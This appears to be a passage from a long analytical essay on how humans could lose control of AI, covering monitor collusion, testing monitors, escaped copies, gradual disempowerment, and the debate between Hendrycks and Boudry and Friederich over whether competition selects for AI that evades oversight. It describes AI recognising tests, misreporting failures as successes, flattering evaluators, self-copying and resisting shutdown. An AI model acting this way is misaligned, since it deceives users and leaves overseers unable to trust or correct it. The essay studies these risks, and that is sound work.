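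Monitors may also collude with the agents they watch. Hammond and colleagues note that schemes in which AI oversees AI tend to rely on the systems having different objectives. An overseer might, for example, score better by reporting what a person would expect to see than by reporting what the agent did. Drexler has argued that developers can prevent collusion fairly easily by restricting how the systems communicate and training them differently. Hammond and colleagues found very few investigations of whether such schemes work.

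Control therefore depends on the monitors, and on whether people have the four abilities over them. Overseeing the monitors is a much smaller job than overseeing the agents directly. People can insert known harmful actions into the stream and count how many the monitor catches. Five hundred of these would be enough to estimate a 5% miss rate to within about two percentage points, whether the agents take a thousand actions an hour or a million. But the test works only if the planted actions look real. AI models now regularly recognise when they are being tested, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and a monitor that was reliable only during tests would still pass.

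### Escape and delegation

People could lose control in a day or over decades. In a sudden loss, AI systems escape. They copy themselves to computers that their operators can't reach, say, and the ability to stop them goes first. In a gradual loss, people hand over one task after another, and every switch still works, but using it costs a little more each year. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the gradual kind as the work of many agents, with no single defining event. (Competition among AI systems could contribute to either kind, if it favours those that are harder to oversee.)

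*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how control might be lost gradually. It starts from an idea similar to Butler's, but applies it to institutions instead of machines. Economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because these institutions depend on people.

People steer these institutions openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also by being necessary to them. For over a century, around 60% of American GDP has gone to pay for labour, so most people have money to spend and firms make what people want. States need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight, and they need most people to obey the law voluntarily. Soldiers and police officers can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on oil or similar income, as an example of what happens when a government needs its citizens less. The rulers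 of these states don't depend on taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of the elites and the army.

If AI could do most jobs better and more cheaply than people, it would remove the need for people, even if no one intended it. A firm that has humans oversee every decision loses business to one that doesn't, and a state that relies on human officials and soldiers falls behind its rivals. As wages shrink, people have less to spend and pay less tax, and strikes no longer stop work. A government funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, and an automated police force has no officers who might refuse orders to disperse protesters.

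The institutions may not make up for one another's failures either. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, it gains leverage over them just as it stops needing them. Companies can spend their growing profits on lobbying for fewer limits on AI. People could lose control this way even if every AI system always did what its owner asked. In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people are comfortable but decide very little. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford land and energy because AI-run businesses outbid them.

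History supports the premise about dependence, but dependence protects people less than it may seem to. Kulveit and colleagues concede that states which needed their people have still seized their property and murdered them. They argue that dependence limited how far such treatment could go, because a system that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed.

### Who would be left without power?

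*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online essay, replies that people own the companies and the data centres. If AI earns no wages, all the income goes to human owners, and if it does earn them, governments can tax it. Power would become extremely concentrated, but some people would still be in charge. If developers had solved alignment, the leaders of a few governments and AI companies would also have truthful AI advisers to warn them. There would be few enough of these leaders to strike a deal. The essay guesses that a world in which everyone loses power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

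That is a strong argument against the claim that nobody would be in control, but most people would find little comfort in it, since a network controlled by a few dozen people is out of everyone else's control. Owners can also keep their property but lose the power that once came with it. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who were in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

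The essay also describes a version of the scenario that its author found more convincing than expected, in which about 20 leading AI companies compete for customers, who increasingly prefer AI that flatters them and plays down the long-term risks. People who still insist on truthful AI deploy less of it, so their share of the economy shrinks. The AI isn't well aligned, though it doesn't seek power.

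Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes matters worse. Real societies also push back, and the expectation of advanced AI could set off major conflict before it arrives, so the path might branch or reverse. Jedlička borrows an image from Roland's history of military technology, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance and propose ways to strengthen it, so the charge of determinism isn't entirely fair, but they give resistance little force. Strikes and refused orders work because institutions need people, so resistance should be strongest early on and weaken as AI takes over the work.

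Nobody has complete control over a market, and no one person decides everything a state does. Losing control of AI networks should therefore mean having less control over them than people now have over markets and states. People do have some control over both, since exchanges halt trading when prices move too violently and voters replace governments. These are crude ways of stopping a system and deciding what succeeds it. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, markets and states have also stayed bearable partly because they couldn't run without people, a safeguard that an AI network might lack.

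### Which losses are reversible?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also argues for waiting, because people will understand a gradual loss of control better once it is under way and can then respond with AI's help. Waiting is reasonable if people can undo the loss later. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) classifies incidents on this basis, separating cases where regaining control is extremely costly from those where it is impossible. The Institute for Security and Technology, quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), counts an operator's inability to return a system to "a previous safe state" as part of losing control. Restoring a single model may only require loading an old file, but restoring a network would also require undoing the changes it has made outside itself.

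| What people have lost | What it takes to get it back | Why waiting makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| A sound version of a model or its instructions | A saved copy | Other systems come to rely on the new version |
| Control of escaped copies | Finding every copy that can still run and spread | The copies multiply and change |
| The skill to do the work by hand | Retraining, perhaps for years | The people who could teach it retire |
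| A substitute for a network that supplies essentials | Building one while the network still runs | More activities come to depend on the network |
| Political and economic leverage | Using whatever leverage remains | Less and less remains |

Escaped copies are hard to recover because a clean-up has to be almost perfect. If there are 1,000 copies and the clean-up has a 99% chance of removing each one, the chance of removing them all is 0.99 to the thousandth power, or about 1 in 23,000. If the chance for each copy rises to 99.99%, the chance of removing them all is about 90%. A surviving copy matters only if it can find chips and power to run on, which is not easy.

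Lost skills are easier to deal with. The port could switch its agents off for one day a year to see what the staff can still do and estimate how harmful a longer stoppage would be. Lost leverage is harder to regain, because people need leverage to recover anything else. A public that no longer has the votes or the economic weight to make its government restrict a network can't use them to win back its influence. By the time the damage is plain, people may no longer be able to repair it, even if no AI system has escaped and every off switch still works.

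## The argument that competition selects for AI that escapes oversight

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems are unlikely to stay obedient to their owners, because competition will spread the ones that are hardest to oversee. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, their PNAS paper of April 2026, give a similar warning. Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, thinks the process begins in the ordinary market for AI. Müller and his colleagues are more worried about open environments in which nobody decides what gets copied. Put together, their argument has five premises:

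1. Populations of AI systems meet the conditions for natural selection.
2. Competition between firms and between states makes selection strong and restraint costly.
3. The variants that spread best tend to act autonomously, gather resources and satisfy their evaluators by whatever works.
4. AI generations turn over faster than oversight adapts.
5. What keeps people cooperative, such as kinship and reciprocity, doesn't reliably extend from AI to people.

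Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, and that people could lose control of their future to these systems. Szathmáry makes a similarly strong claim in the press release from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, warning that evolvable AI could replace people or at least dominate them.

### What "selfish" means

Hendrycks uses "selfish" in an evolutionary sense, for behaviour that helps a system spread its own information, often at others' expense. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite of cattle, is selfish in this sense. It infects an ant and makes the ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a cow is likely to eat it. Flukes do this because ancestors that did it left more offspring, and they need no plan or ill will toward the ant. Because "selfish" here implies nothing about motives, pointing out that AI has no feelings or ambitions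 does not rebut his argument.

A better objection is that present AI may not be selfish even in the fluke's sense. *Instrumental succession*, a paper on the transfer of agency to AI, criticizes much speculation about AI for assuming that it will behave like an evolved organism. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry makes the point more precisely by comparing a chatbot with a moth that has deceptive markings on its wings. The moth doesn't know what it is doing, but its genes spread if the deception works. When a chatbot writes something deceptive, he argues, its future copying doesn't depend on whether anyone is deceived. To show that AI deception had evolved, he writes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, one would need to see deceptive agents outcompete honest ones over many generations and pass their deceptiveness on to their offspring.

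This is a good test, and nobody has yet shown that AI passes it. But Boudry's claim that nothing depends on the deception is more convincing for a single conversation than for a whole line of models. Developers keep the versions that score well and build on them, so if misleading a grader raises the score, it affects which versions they build on.

Hendrycks defines "selfish" so broadly that his argument is harder to assess. He counts an AI system as selfish if it automates a task and leaves people jobless, even if it has no concept of a human. That definition would also cover a combine harvester. For questions about control, it is more useful to call a trait selfish only if it helps a system spread by harming people or weakening their control over it.

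Selfish motives could come later. Hendrycks suggests that if AI systems could edit their own values, those that came to value their own spread above everything else would displace the rest, which he calls "fitness convergence". This is conjecture, and the fluke is a reason to doubt that selfish motives are necessary, since a system can spread very well without valuing anything.

### 1. AI populations meet the conditions for selection

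This premise is established for families of fine-tuned models, which vary, inherit and spread at different rates. Hendrycks argues that it can hold with much less, because even a model trained from scratch inherits something if its developers reuse an earlier model's design and data. He compares AI to web browsers. Microsoft pushed Internet Explorer onto users for years, but people abandoned it for better browsers, and its replacement runs on the same underlying technology as Google's rival browser, Chrome.

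Many things meet the conditions without escaping human control. Hendrycks's own list of things that evolve includes musical genres, car designs and legal systems. Boudry and Friederich (2025) make a similar objection to his argument in *The Selfish Machine*. In the paper's abstract, which Quillette reprints, they argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian the more that intelligent agents direct it, so meeting the minimum conditions doesn't show that selfish traits will follow.

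Hendrycks partly anticipates this. He notes that car designs aren't agents and political parties can't exist without people, whereas AI systems can act and might one day manage without us. He also accepts that once the conditions are met, what matters is the intensity of selection, which he expects to be high if AI systems adapt quickly, if there are many different ones, or if competition is fierce. Nobody has a way to measure that intensity for AI, which is why Rana and Singh ask for a reproducible way of telling when a deployment has become evolvable enough to need controls. The premise is true, but the argument's conclusion depends mostly on the other premises.

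### 2. Competition makes selection strong and restraint costly

At first, a company that uses AI to write its advertisements has someone check every one. If a year goes by with nothing to correct, the checking looks like a waste of money, and a rival that has already stopped checking is cheaper and faster. In Hendrycks's account, the company then stops giving detailed instructions and just asks for a new campaign. Eventually it gives the AI a bank account and the power to hire and fire. The company takes each step because it saves money, even though nobody involved wants to give up control.

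For states, he imagines a war in which leaders put the risk of losing control of more autonomous AI weapons at 10%, but expect certain defeat if they hold back and the enemy doesn't. We can work out when this becomes a trap. Suppose that losing the war costs a country 1 unit, and that if either side loses control of its AI, both countries suffer a loss of 3. If the two sides make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. The expected costs to one country are then:

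| | Enemy holds back | Enemy delegates to AI |
|---|---|---|
| **We hold back** | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| **We delegate to AI** | 0.3 | 1.07 |

When both sides delegate, the chance that at least one of them loses control is 1 − 0.9², or 19%, which adds 0.57 to the expected loss of 0.5 from the even chance of defeat. Delegating gives us a lower expected loss whatever the enemy does, and the enemy can reason in the same way. Both countries therefore delegate and end up with an expected loss of 1.07, when it would have been 0.5 if both had held back.

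But suppose the leaders think losing control is ten times as bad as losing the war. If the enemy holds back, the expected harm is 1.0 from delegating and 0.5 from holding back. If the enemy delegates, the figures are 2.4 and 2.0. Holding back is better either way, so the trap disappears. With these odds, that happens once leaders think losing control is more than about five and a half times as bad as defeat. How much leaders stand to lose by holding back therefore depends partly on what they believe, which gives a practical reason for Hendrycks's plea that governments and companies recognise AI as a catastrophic threat.

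He cites the history of AI as evidence that competition is already eroding safety. As AI systems improved, people understood less of how they worked. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. Twenty years later, AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Large language models pick up abilities that their developers did not plan or notice before release.

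I think this history shows less than Hendrycks wants.

Deep Blue could only play chess. People adopted a method that could do far more and happened to be harder to inspect, so they weren't choosing between a safe and an unsafe version of the same product. Better evidence would compare products that differed only in how closely people could oversee them.

Competition and safety also coexist in some industries. Commercial aviation is highly competitive, yet Hendrycks himself reports that deaths in the United States fell by 95% over two decades under a regulator that approves each new aircraft. For AI, Boudry cites the writer Will Rinehart, who argues that companies are racing towards better alignment, since newer models do better on alignment tests. On aviation, Hendrycks says the rules were "written in blood", after crashes that everyone could see. A slow loss of oversight produces no such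 visible accidents, and alignment tests can reward only the behaviour they can detect. It is therefore plausible that restraint puts companies at a competitive disadvantage, and more plausible where the harm falls on outsiders or shows up late.

### 3. The best spreaders are autonomous, acquisitive and good at passing tests

Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and has some extra options, so Hendrycks expects agents with weaker constraints to do better on average, even if they seldom use those options. He likewise expects an agent that a business can't easily do without to outlast one that is easy to switch off.

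People also select for some of these traits on purpose. Livestock breeders chose animals for their milk or their coats, which didn't affect whether a farmer could control them. According to Müller and his colleagues, developers select AI for cognitive ability, which is what lets people control other species. In their reply to Boudry, they call this a trade-off between utility and controllability (Müller and colleagues). Boudry objects that greater ability needn't come with any drive to escape.

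There is good evidence that systems satisfy their evaluators by whatever means work. Hendrycks describes an AI agent that was supposed to win a boat race but received points for hitting targets along the course. It went round in circles hitting the same three targets, crashed into other boats, caught fire and still scored higher than agents that raced properly. Volkswagen deliberately did something similar, with software that cut its cars' emissions only during tests.

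Evolution inside computers also provides evidence. In Tierra, a digital world from the early 1990s, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved, then parasites of those parasites, as well as deception, though nobody had selected for any of them. Manipulation doesn't require great intelligence either. The HUN-REN release gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates the behaviour of mammals. The release adds that AI and people draw on common resources, so an efficient self-replicator will "sooner or later" divert what people need to survive. This conclusion assumes that nothing else limits the replicator's growth, so it doesn't hold for a system whose electricity someone can cut off.

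The most serious difficulty for the premise is that most AI systems, unlike the programs in Tierra, have customers. Boudry argues that companies, regulators and consumers all push for AI that is obedient and helpful, to the point of being annoyingly cautious, and that when developers see signs of deception, they train it out of the next release. Hendrycks also lists usefulness first among the traits that help AI spread. He concedes that seeking power can backfire, since an agent that hoards everything may lose to one that shares its resources with its offspring.

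Customers, however, can select only for the helpfulness they can see. Take an honest model that completes 80% of its tasks and reports the other 20% as failures. Its rival completes only 75%, but passes off half of its failures as successes. To a customer who checks nothing, the rival seems to succeed 87.5% of the time, and it outsells the better model. If customers catch some of the false successes and count them as ordinary failures, the rival still looks better until they catch 60%. (Real customers would probably resent a lie more than an honest failure, so a lower rate might be enough.)

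How well this works depends on the task. It is much easier to see whether a program runs than whether it has a hidden security flaw, and bad pension advice may go unnoticed for decades. Hendrycks makes the same point about training, where people who try to reward a model for being right actually reward it for saying what they think is right, which can teach it to flatter them.

Even a firm that can check everything its AI does will select for AI that helps the firm, which may harm others. A sales agent that misleads buyers without getting caught, for example, is very helpful to the seller. Boudry accepts that people will breed harmful AI in this way, as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive, but he attributes the harm to human intentions, not evolution. He may be right about the blame, but buyers are misled either way, and if such agents bring in more money, more firms will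 copy them.

It is well established that optimisation can exploit a weak test. It is plausible that markets will reward the same behaviour wherever customers can't check the results, but the general claim that the most successful AI will seek power and evade control is still conjecture.

### 4. AI generations turn over faster than oversight adapts

Hendrycks points out that computer chips operate at least a million times faster than neurons. A mind that ran a million times faster than ours would have the equivalent of 11 days to think about each second of a conversation. He expects that AI systems able to edit their own code will change hundreds or thousands of times an hour. Steels calls the potential speed of AI evolution "deeply alarming" in the HUN-REN release.

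Suppose that one system in a thousand has a trait that makes it harder to oversee, and that systems with the trait spread 10% faster per generation. Systems with the trait will make up half the population after about 72 generations. That gives people 72 years to notice if a generation takes a year, less than 17 months if it takes a week, and three days if it takes an hour. A government that needs two years to pass a law could act in time only in the first case.

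But a generation of AI systems takes longer than chip speed suggests, because someone or something has to try out the new variant and copy it. A trial takes as long as the task it tests, so a company that wants to know whether an AI manager can get through a quarter without losing money has to wait three months. Hourly generations are realistic for shared memory files, but hardly for large models. Oversight can also move faster than legislation, since a developer can withdraw a faulty version the same day.

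The argument has a deeper problem, because its evidence that evolution produces selfishness comes mostly from flukes, lions and digital parasites, which evolved by blind selection. The quickest changes in AI come from learning and deliberate redesign. If AI changes quickly because intelligent designers direct the changes, we can infer less about it from these examples.

Hendrycks replies that designers are not free to build whatever they like. A developer who makes a system more competitive to stay in business is selecting the same traits that natural selection would, so Hendrycks sees little point in separating artificial from natural selection. This reply is reasonable if competition is fierce and rewards harmful traits. But those are two of the argument's other premises, so rapid change adds no independent reason to expect selfishness, though it does make any trend harder to correct in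 time.

It is established that instructions and memory files can change faster than laws. It is plausible that whole models will too, but Hendrycks's description of generations that last minutes is conjecture.

### 5. What keeps people cooperative doesn't extend to AI

Evolution has produced a great deal of cooperation, which seems to count against expecting only selfishness from it. Vampire bats share blood with group members that have failed to feed, and worker ants spend their lives raising the queen's young. Hendrycks responds by going through the mechanisms behind such behaviour and asking whether each would make AI cooperate with people.

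The mathematics is clearest for kinship. According to a rule due to the biologist W. D. Hamilton, natural selection favours helping a relative when

$$rb > c$$

where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the relative, and *r* is their relatedness. (Hendrycks gives the inequality the wrong way round, which looks like a slip and doesn't affect his conclusion.) For full sisters in most animals *r* is one half, so helping pays if the benefit is more than twice the cost. For an exact copy of an AI system *r* can be as high as 1, and helping pays whenever the benefit exceeds the cost at all. Between an AI system and a person it is zero, and no benefit is large enough. Kin selection could therefore make AI systems very loyal to one another without making them any kinder to us.

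Reciprocity means helping those who will return the favour, or who will hear about it and help you later. It works between strangers and even between species, but only while both sides have something to offer. Hendrycks notes, for example, that people rarely cooperate with ravens. Group ties have the same limitation, because a group of people and AI systems will outcompete a group of only AI systems if the people contribute something, and otherwise the people are a burden. Strong groups can also be vicious to outsiders, as chimpanzees are.

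Hendrycks doubts that anyone should bet the future on a sufficiently intelligent AI working out that it ought to treat people well. He argues that this would protect us only if moral truths exist and reason can discover them, they are good for people when AI applies them, and AI acts on them. An AI that set out to maximise total pleasure might decide that people take up too much space and energy.

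Hendrycks is more hopeful about institutions. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm found that human groups restrain would-be tyrants by banding together against them, and Hendrycks suggests that AI systems with differing goals could restrain a rogue system in the same way. But this works only if no single system is stronger than the rest combined, and it would be disastrous if the systems banded together against people instead.

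Two things weaken this premise. First, AI still needs people to build its chips, pay its bills and keep its power on, so there is a basis for reciprocity for now. Second, Hamilton's rule and the other mechanisms explain how cooperation arises among creatures that nobody designed, but people can train an AI system to be helpful and decline to copy it if it isn't, without any kinship between them. Hendrycks would answer that if being helpful puts a system at any disadvantage, it will lose out to rivals that aren't helpful. That is true only if someone is free to build those rivals, and if whoever does the copying doesn't value the helpfulness more than what they give up for it.

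The point about kinship follows directly from well-established theory. Reciprocity would plausibly weaken as AI came to need people less. Whether AI will ever gain nothing from people is conjecture.

### Why imperfect control can backfire

Müller and his colleagues warn that any imperfect attempt to stop dangerous AI systems from reproducing will select most strongly for those that evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

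A drug that kills more ordinary bacteria at first also selects much more strongly for resistance. If one bacterium in a population of a million has a mutation that protects it from a drug, and the drug kills 99.99% of the others, about 100 ordinary bacteria survive along with the mutant. The resistant share has risen from one in a million to about one in a hundred. If the survivors multiply back to a million and the patient takes the drug again, about 9,900 resistant bacteria and only 99 ordinary ones survive, so 99% of the population is resistant after two treatments. A drug that killed half of the ordinary bacteria each time would need about 20 treatments to bring the resistant share to half.

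Safety tests might select for AI that behaves well only during tests, much as a drug selects for resistance. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, by Lehman and colleagues, describes an example in digital organisms. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop the organisms from evolving to replicate faster, so he tested each mutant separately and deleted the fast ones. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop replicating during it. When he disguised the test, they evolved to speed up only some of the time, at random, so some still passed.

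Hendrycks sees a similar pattern in human societies, which have punished aggression and deceit for thousands of generations without getting rid of either, because many people inclined to them behave well when they might get caught. Developers who delete every model they catch deceiving them may likewise be left with either honest models or models that are good at not getting caught, and they can't tell which from the test results alone.

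The effect occurs only if some systems have or acquire a way to evade the control and pass it on, and the survivors can then multiply. Imperfect drugs still cure people because the immune system often kills the remaining bacteria before they can recover. A developer who tests five versions of a model and releases one also selects far less strongly for evasion than Ofria did over thousands of generations.

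Boudry agrees that if AI systems ever reproduced on their own in the wild, attempts to eradicate them would select for systems that are harder to eradicate, but he doubts that the result would be a catastrophe. Hackers and antivirus companies have been in an arms race for decades, and some viruses alter their own code to avoid detection, yet defenders have always caught up before every computer was infected. This record is somewhat reassuring, but people write most new computer viruses, so defenders have mainly had to keep pace with other people. They would probably need AI of their own to defend against AI systems that improved themselves.

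Selection is known to favor evasion in bacteria and digital organisms, and it plausibly does the same in AI wherever many variants face the same imperfect test. Müller and his colleagues conclude in the HUN-REN release that human control over AI reproduction has to be "absolute and complete", a level of control no one has achieved over any technology that is easy to copy.

Doctors have a less demanding answer, which is to combine drugs. If one bacterium in a million resists the first drug, one in a million resists the second, and the two kinds of resistance are independent, only one in a trillion resists both. Hendrycks similarly recommends layering safety measures for AI, and compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, whose holes do little harm if they are in different places. As with the port's two monitors, the layers help much less if they fail together. For example, an AI system that could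 tell when it was being tested might get past every test.

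## The argument that AI's descendants stay domesticated and dependent

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich answer Hendrycks by arguing that whether selection produces selfishness depends on who does the selecting. They use the example of dogs. Dogs have lived with people for about 15,000 years, and most are far gentler with us than wolves are.

Proponents call a population domesticated when people control its reproduction. They argue that AI qualifies because developers and customers decide which systems get copied. This kind of selection, they say, favours whatever the selectors want, which for AI is mostly usefulness and docility. They add that competition among the selectors doesn't change this, as long as customers and regulators reward safe products.

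Other writers argue separately that AI needs people to make its chips, run its power stations and mend what breaks, so even a lineage that had escaped human control couldn't yet do without people.

### Who decides what gets copied

Biologists don't agree on what domestication is. *Domestication of the Dromedary Revisited and Its Consequences for Legislation* treats it as a form of mutualism, a relationship in which both sides gain. On that definition, calling AI domesticated would assume that both sides gain, which is the point in dispute. *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept* gives another reason to leave human benefit out of the definition: an animal's status would depend on whether people had noticed a use for it. Boudry and Friederich use the most common test, control of reproduction. A population is domesticated if people decide which animals breed, and feral if the animals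 have escaped and choose for themselves.

By this test, AI has been domesticated so far, because people have chosen which models to build and when to release them. OpenAI developed GPT-5, for example. It did not arise from GPT-4 competing with other models in the wild and making altered copies of itself. As agents take over more of the research, though, developers may end up only approving what the agents propose.

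Domesticating animals means breeding a distinct population, not just taming individuals. *The Australian dingo* quotes Jared Diamond's example of Hannibal's war elephants, which were tamed wild animals. Taming an elephant doesn't make its calves tame. With AI this difference largely disappears, because a developer who has trained one model to behave can copy it exactly. Docility can therefore spread much faster than it did in dogs. But anyone who has the weights can also try to train the docility out, and every copy of the altered model will have the change.

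### Breeding for docility

Owners usually kill a dog that attacks people, or at least stop it breeding, so aggressive dogs leave fewer descendants. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to treat deceitful or power-hungry AI the same way. They quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who predicted that systems even slightly better at serving people would multiply while the rest died out. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, a popular version of the argument, adds that companies rush to update chatbots that encourage suicide or urge users to leave their spouses. Users can see and complain about those faults, however.

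Breeding also has limits. Human Progress concedes that cattle and sheep still kick and bleat in distress after thousands of years on farms, because nobody has managed to breed self-preservation out of them. The essay argues that AI should have no trace of this instinct. AI starts with an advantage because it has no wild ancestors that had to fight for their lives. But language models are trained on an enormous amount of human writing, and Boudry himself explains the deceptive things they write as imitation of people, so developers may still have something to breed out.

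Hendrycks would say that competition overrides what breeders want, but Boudry and Friederich point to industries where it didn't. After the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious failures in the airline's security, legal settlements helped bankrupt it. Critics of nuclear energy once predicted that rival suppliers would cut corners to build cheap reactors, but nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources per unit of energy produced.

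The nuclear example supports their argument less than the airline example does. Few households choose their electricity based on a reactor's safety record, so regulators probably did more than customers to make reactors safe. This is evidence that strict rules can survive competition, not that competition itself produces safety.

Boudry and Friederich also admit that AI differs from both industries in two ways. First, engineers know the main ways a reactor can fail, such as losing its coolant, but a general-purpose AI system can go wrong in too many ways to list. Second, large models are opaque. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders have always worked without understanding the organisms they were changing, citing potato varieties that turned poisonous when breeding reactivated a dormant gene. The potatoes show that people can control what they breed without understanding it, but also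 that this control doesn't prevent nasty surprises.

A model that understood how people were selecting it might hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich think that this objection comes close to being circular, because a model must already be selfish before it has anything to hide. For natural selection to be responsible, selfishness would have to build up gradually over many generations while designers failed to select against it. That is a fair reply about a scheming model. It works less well against the digital organisms that evolved to pass Charles Ofria's test, since they had no aims to hide and the test itself favoured the ones that slipped through. (Those organisms did copy themselves, however, and nobody was selecting them for helpfulness.)

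### The exchange in PNAS

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry criticised the comparison with domestication in their PNAS paper on evolvable AI. Boudry replied in a letter to the journal, *Domesticated, not feral*, and they answered him on 2 July 2026. Both sides think uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, but they disagree about how near it is. In his letter, as Müller and colleagues quote it, Boudry calls their "assessment of how close we are to a dangerous Darwinian regime" overstated.

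Boudry's longer essay sets out a dispute about how many people do the selecting. The PNAS paper objects that when anyone can download a model's weights and alter them, the situation looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry answers that thousands of people with different tastes are still breeders, since no central programme produced medieval crops or most dog breeds either. He thinks this variety makes AI less likely to converge on one selfish type.

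That is probably right about the average AI system. But even one selfish lineage could cause harm, and the more developers there are, the more likely at least one will produce something dangerous. If each of 1,000 independent developers had a one in 1,000 chance of doing so, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one did.

Boudry argues that greater ability needn't erode control, citing chess programs, which have far surpassed the best grandmasters without becoming any harder to control. But a chess program has no information about the world outside the board, so it is a poor guide to systems that understand what they are and how people train them. Boudry and Friederich write in their joint paper that developers will have strong incentives to build such systems.

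Müller and colleagues stand by their objection that breeders can test only outward behaviour and may miss rare, catastrophic failures. If a model does something disastrous once in a million tasks, a developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of seeing the fault, and would need three million trials for a 95% chance. If customers then give the model 100 million tasks a day, the fault occurs about 100 times a day.

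Boudry concedes this risk, but says that all breeding was like this until recently, since people selected dogs for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. That is true of the method, but a faulty model could do more damage. A dog with a hidden fault may bite a few people, while thousands of copies of a faulty model may encounter the trigger on the same day.

Müller and colleagues also reply that deception, whether it evolved or came from training, gives AI leverage over people, especially when the AI can act as well. AI could use this leverage to gain further abilities, including the ability to make copies that vary and pass on their differences. Boudry repeats that no self-interest lies behind a model's deception, and compares such deception with a chatbot's declaration of love.

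Boudry may be right about the self-interest, but deception can give an AI leverage without it. Someone who hands over a password to a convincing liar has lost control of it, whatever the liar's motive. Boudry's point counts against the claim that deceptive AI has already evolved, but Müller and his colleagues need only the weaker claim that deception could help AI get out of human control.

Müller and his colleagues see another way out in self-copying, which AI systems have already managed in experiments.

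They had also asked in the original paper whether AI was approaching a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the coronavirus's lineage had undergone hundreds of millions of years of selection in the wild, while AI has undergone none. They replied that he had misread the comparison, which was meant to show that people knew the routes by which new animal diseases reach humans and could have restricted them. Boudry doubts that anyone could have mapped every route, since many epidemiologists expected the next pandemic to be influenza. He thinks it will be just as hard to predict which escaped AI would cause trouble. If so, rules aimed at particular kinds of AI will miss some that cause trouble, which is a reason to restrict self-replication in general.

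Their last disagreement is about precaution. Müller and colleagues cite the Rio Declaration of 1992, which says that scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They conclude that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, people must act on the worst of them. Boudry replies that caution can also cause deaths. Several countries suspended the AstraZeneca COVID vaccine for fear of blood clots, although by his account the vaccine prevented more clots than it caused.

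Part of his complaint doesn't apply to the Rio wording, because a measure that does more harm than good isn't cost-effective. The complaint applies more to their own stronger version, which doesn't allow for weighing costs. Still, the two sides disagree much less about what to do than about how worried to be. He accepts that catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve special treatment, and he supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents.

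### Cats, fighting dogs and escaped pigs

If domestication means controlling an animal's reproduction, cats are barely domesticated. According to *The Gaze Communications Between Dogs/Cats and Humans*, they began living alongside people about 10,000 years ago, mainly because they hunted rodents, and people did not breed them selectively. Most still choose their own mates. Yet cats and people get on well enough, so control of reproduction can't be necessary for a good relationship. They get on partly because cats are small. A leopard-sized cat with the same habits would be a much worse companion, and AI systems may not stay weaker than their owners.

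Fighting dogs have the opposite problem. People control the breeding of the American Bully XL, but these dogs can be dangerous, sometimes even to their owners. Boudry and Friederich themselves conclude that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". An army that selected AI for its ability to kill would be breeding domesticated AI. Their argument supports only the claim that AI will suit its breeders.

Escaped pigs are a harder case for this argument. *A workflow to design new directed domestication programs* notes that domestication is reversible. Farmers controlled the breeding of pigs' ancestors for thousands of years, yet pigs that escape can live and breed without people, and they have become serious pests in parts of the United States and Australia.

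Some traits that people bred into an animal may survive its escape. A reader commenting on an essay by Boudry pointed out that feral dogs keep the shorter jaws of their domesticated ancestors and are still more likely to lick a person than to bite. The reader suggested that escaped AI would likewise keep much of its docility. That seems plausible for the first few generations. After that, it would depend on how much docility reduced an AI's ability to reproduce. For example, a copy that shut itself down whenever a stranger asked would leave fewer descendants than one that didn't.

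Boudry and Friederich concede this danger. If AI systems reproduced without supervision and competed for computing time and money over many generations, they, much like Hendrycks, would expect the survivors to seek dominance and resist shutdown. Such competition might arise through human error or because someone set it up on purpose. Boudry has since written that some AI will plausibly go feral at some point.

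They add that AI could leave human control without coming under natural selection, since an intelligent system might plan its own successors. In that case their claim about evolution would still hold, but people would no longer be able to decide which systems come next.

### Nearly forty years of computer worms

Boudry thinks feral AI would not be a catastrophe, mainly because malicious software has never taken over the internet. Viruses and worms, which copy themselves from machine to machine, have been loose since the 1980s. Boudry calls this a "decades-long natural experiment in self-propagating software".

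By itself, the record isn't very strong evidence. If the chance of a takeover had been the same every year since the 1988 outbreak, thirty-eight years without one would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a yearly chance above about 7.6%. Our confidence that ordinary worms won't take over comes mostly from knowing how they work and how little they can do, and much of that knowledge doesn't apply to AI.

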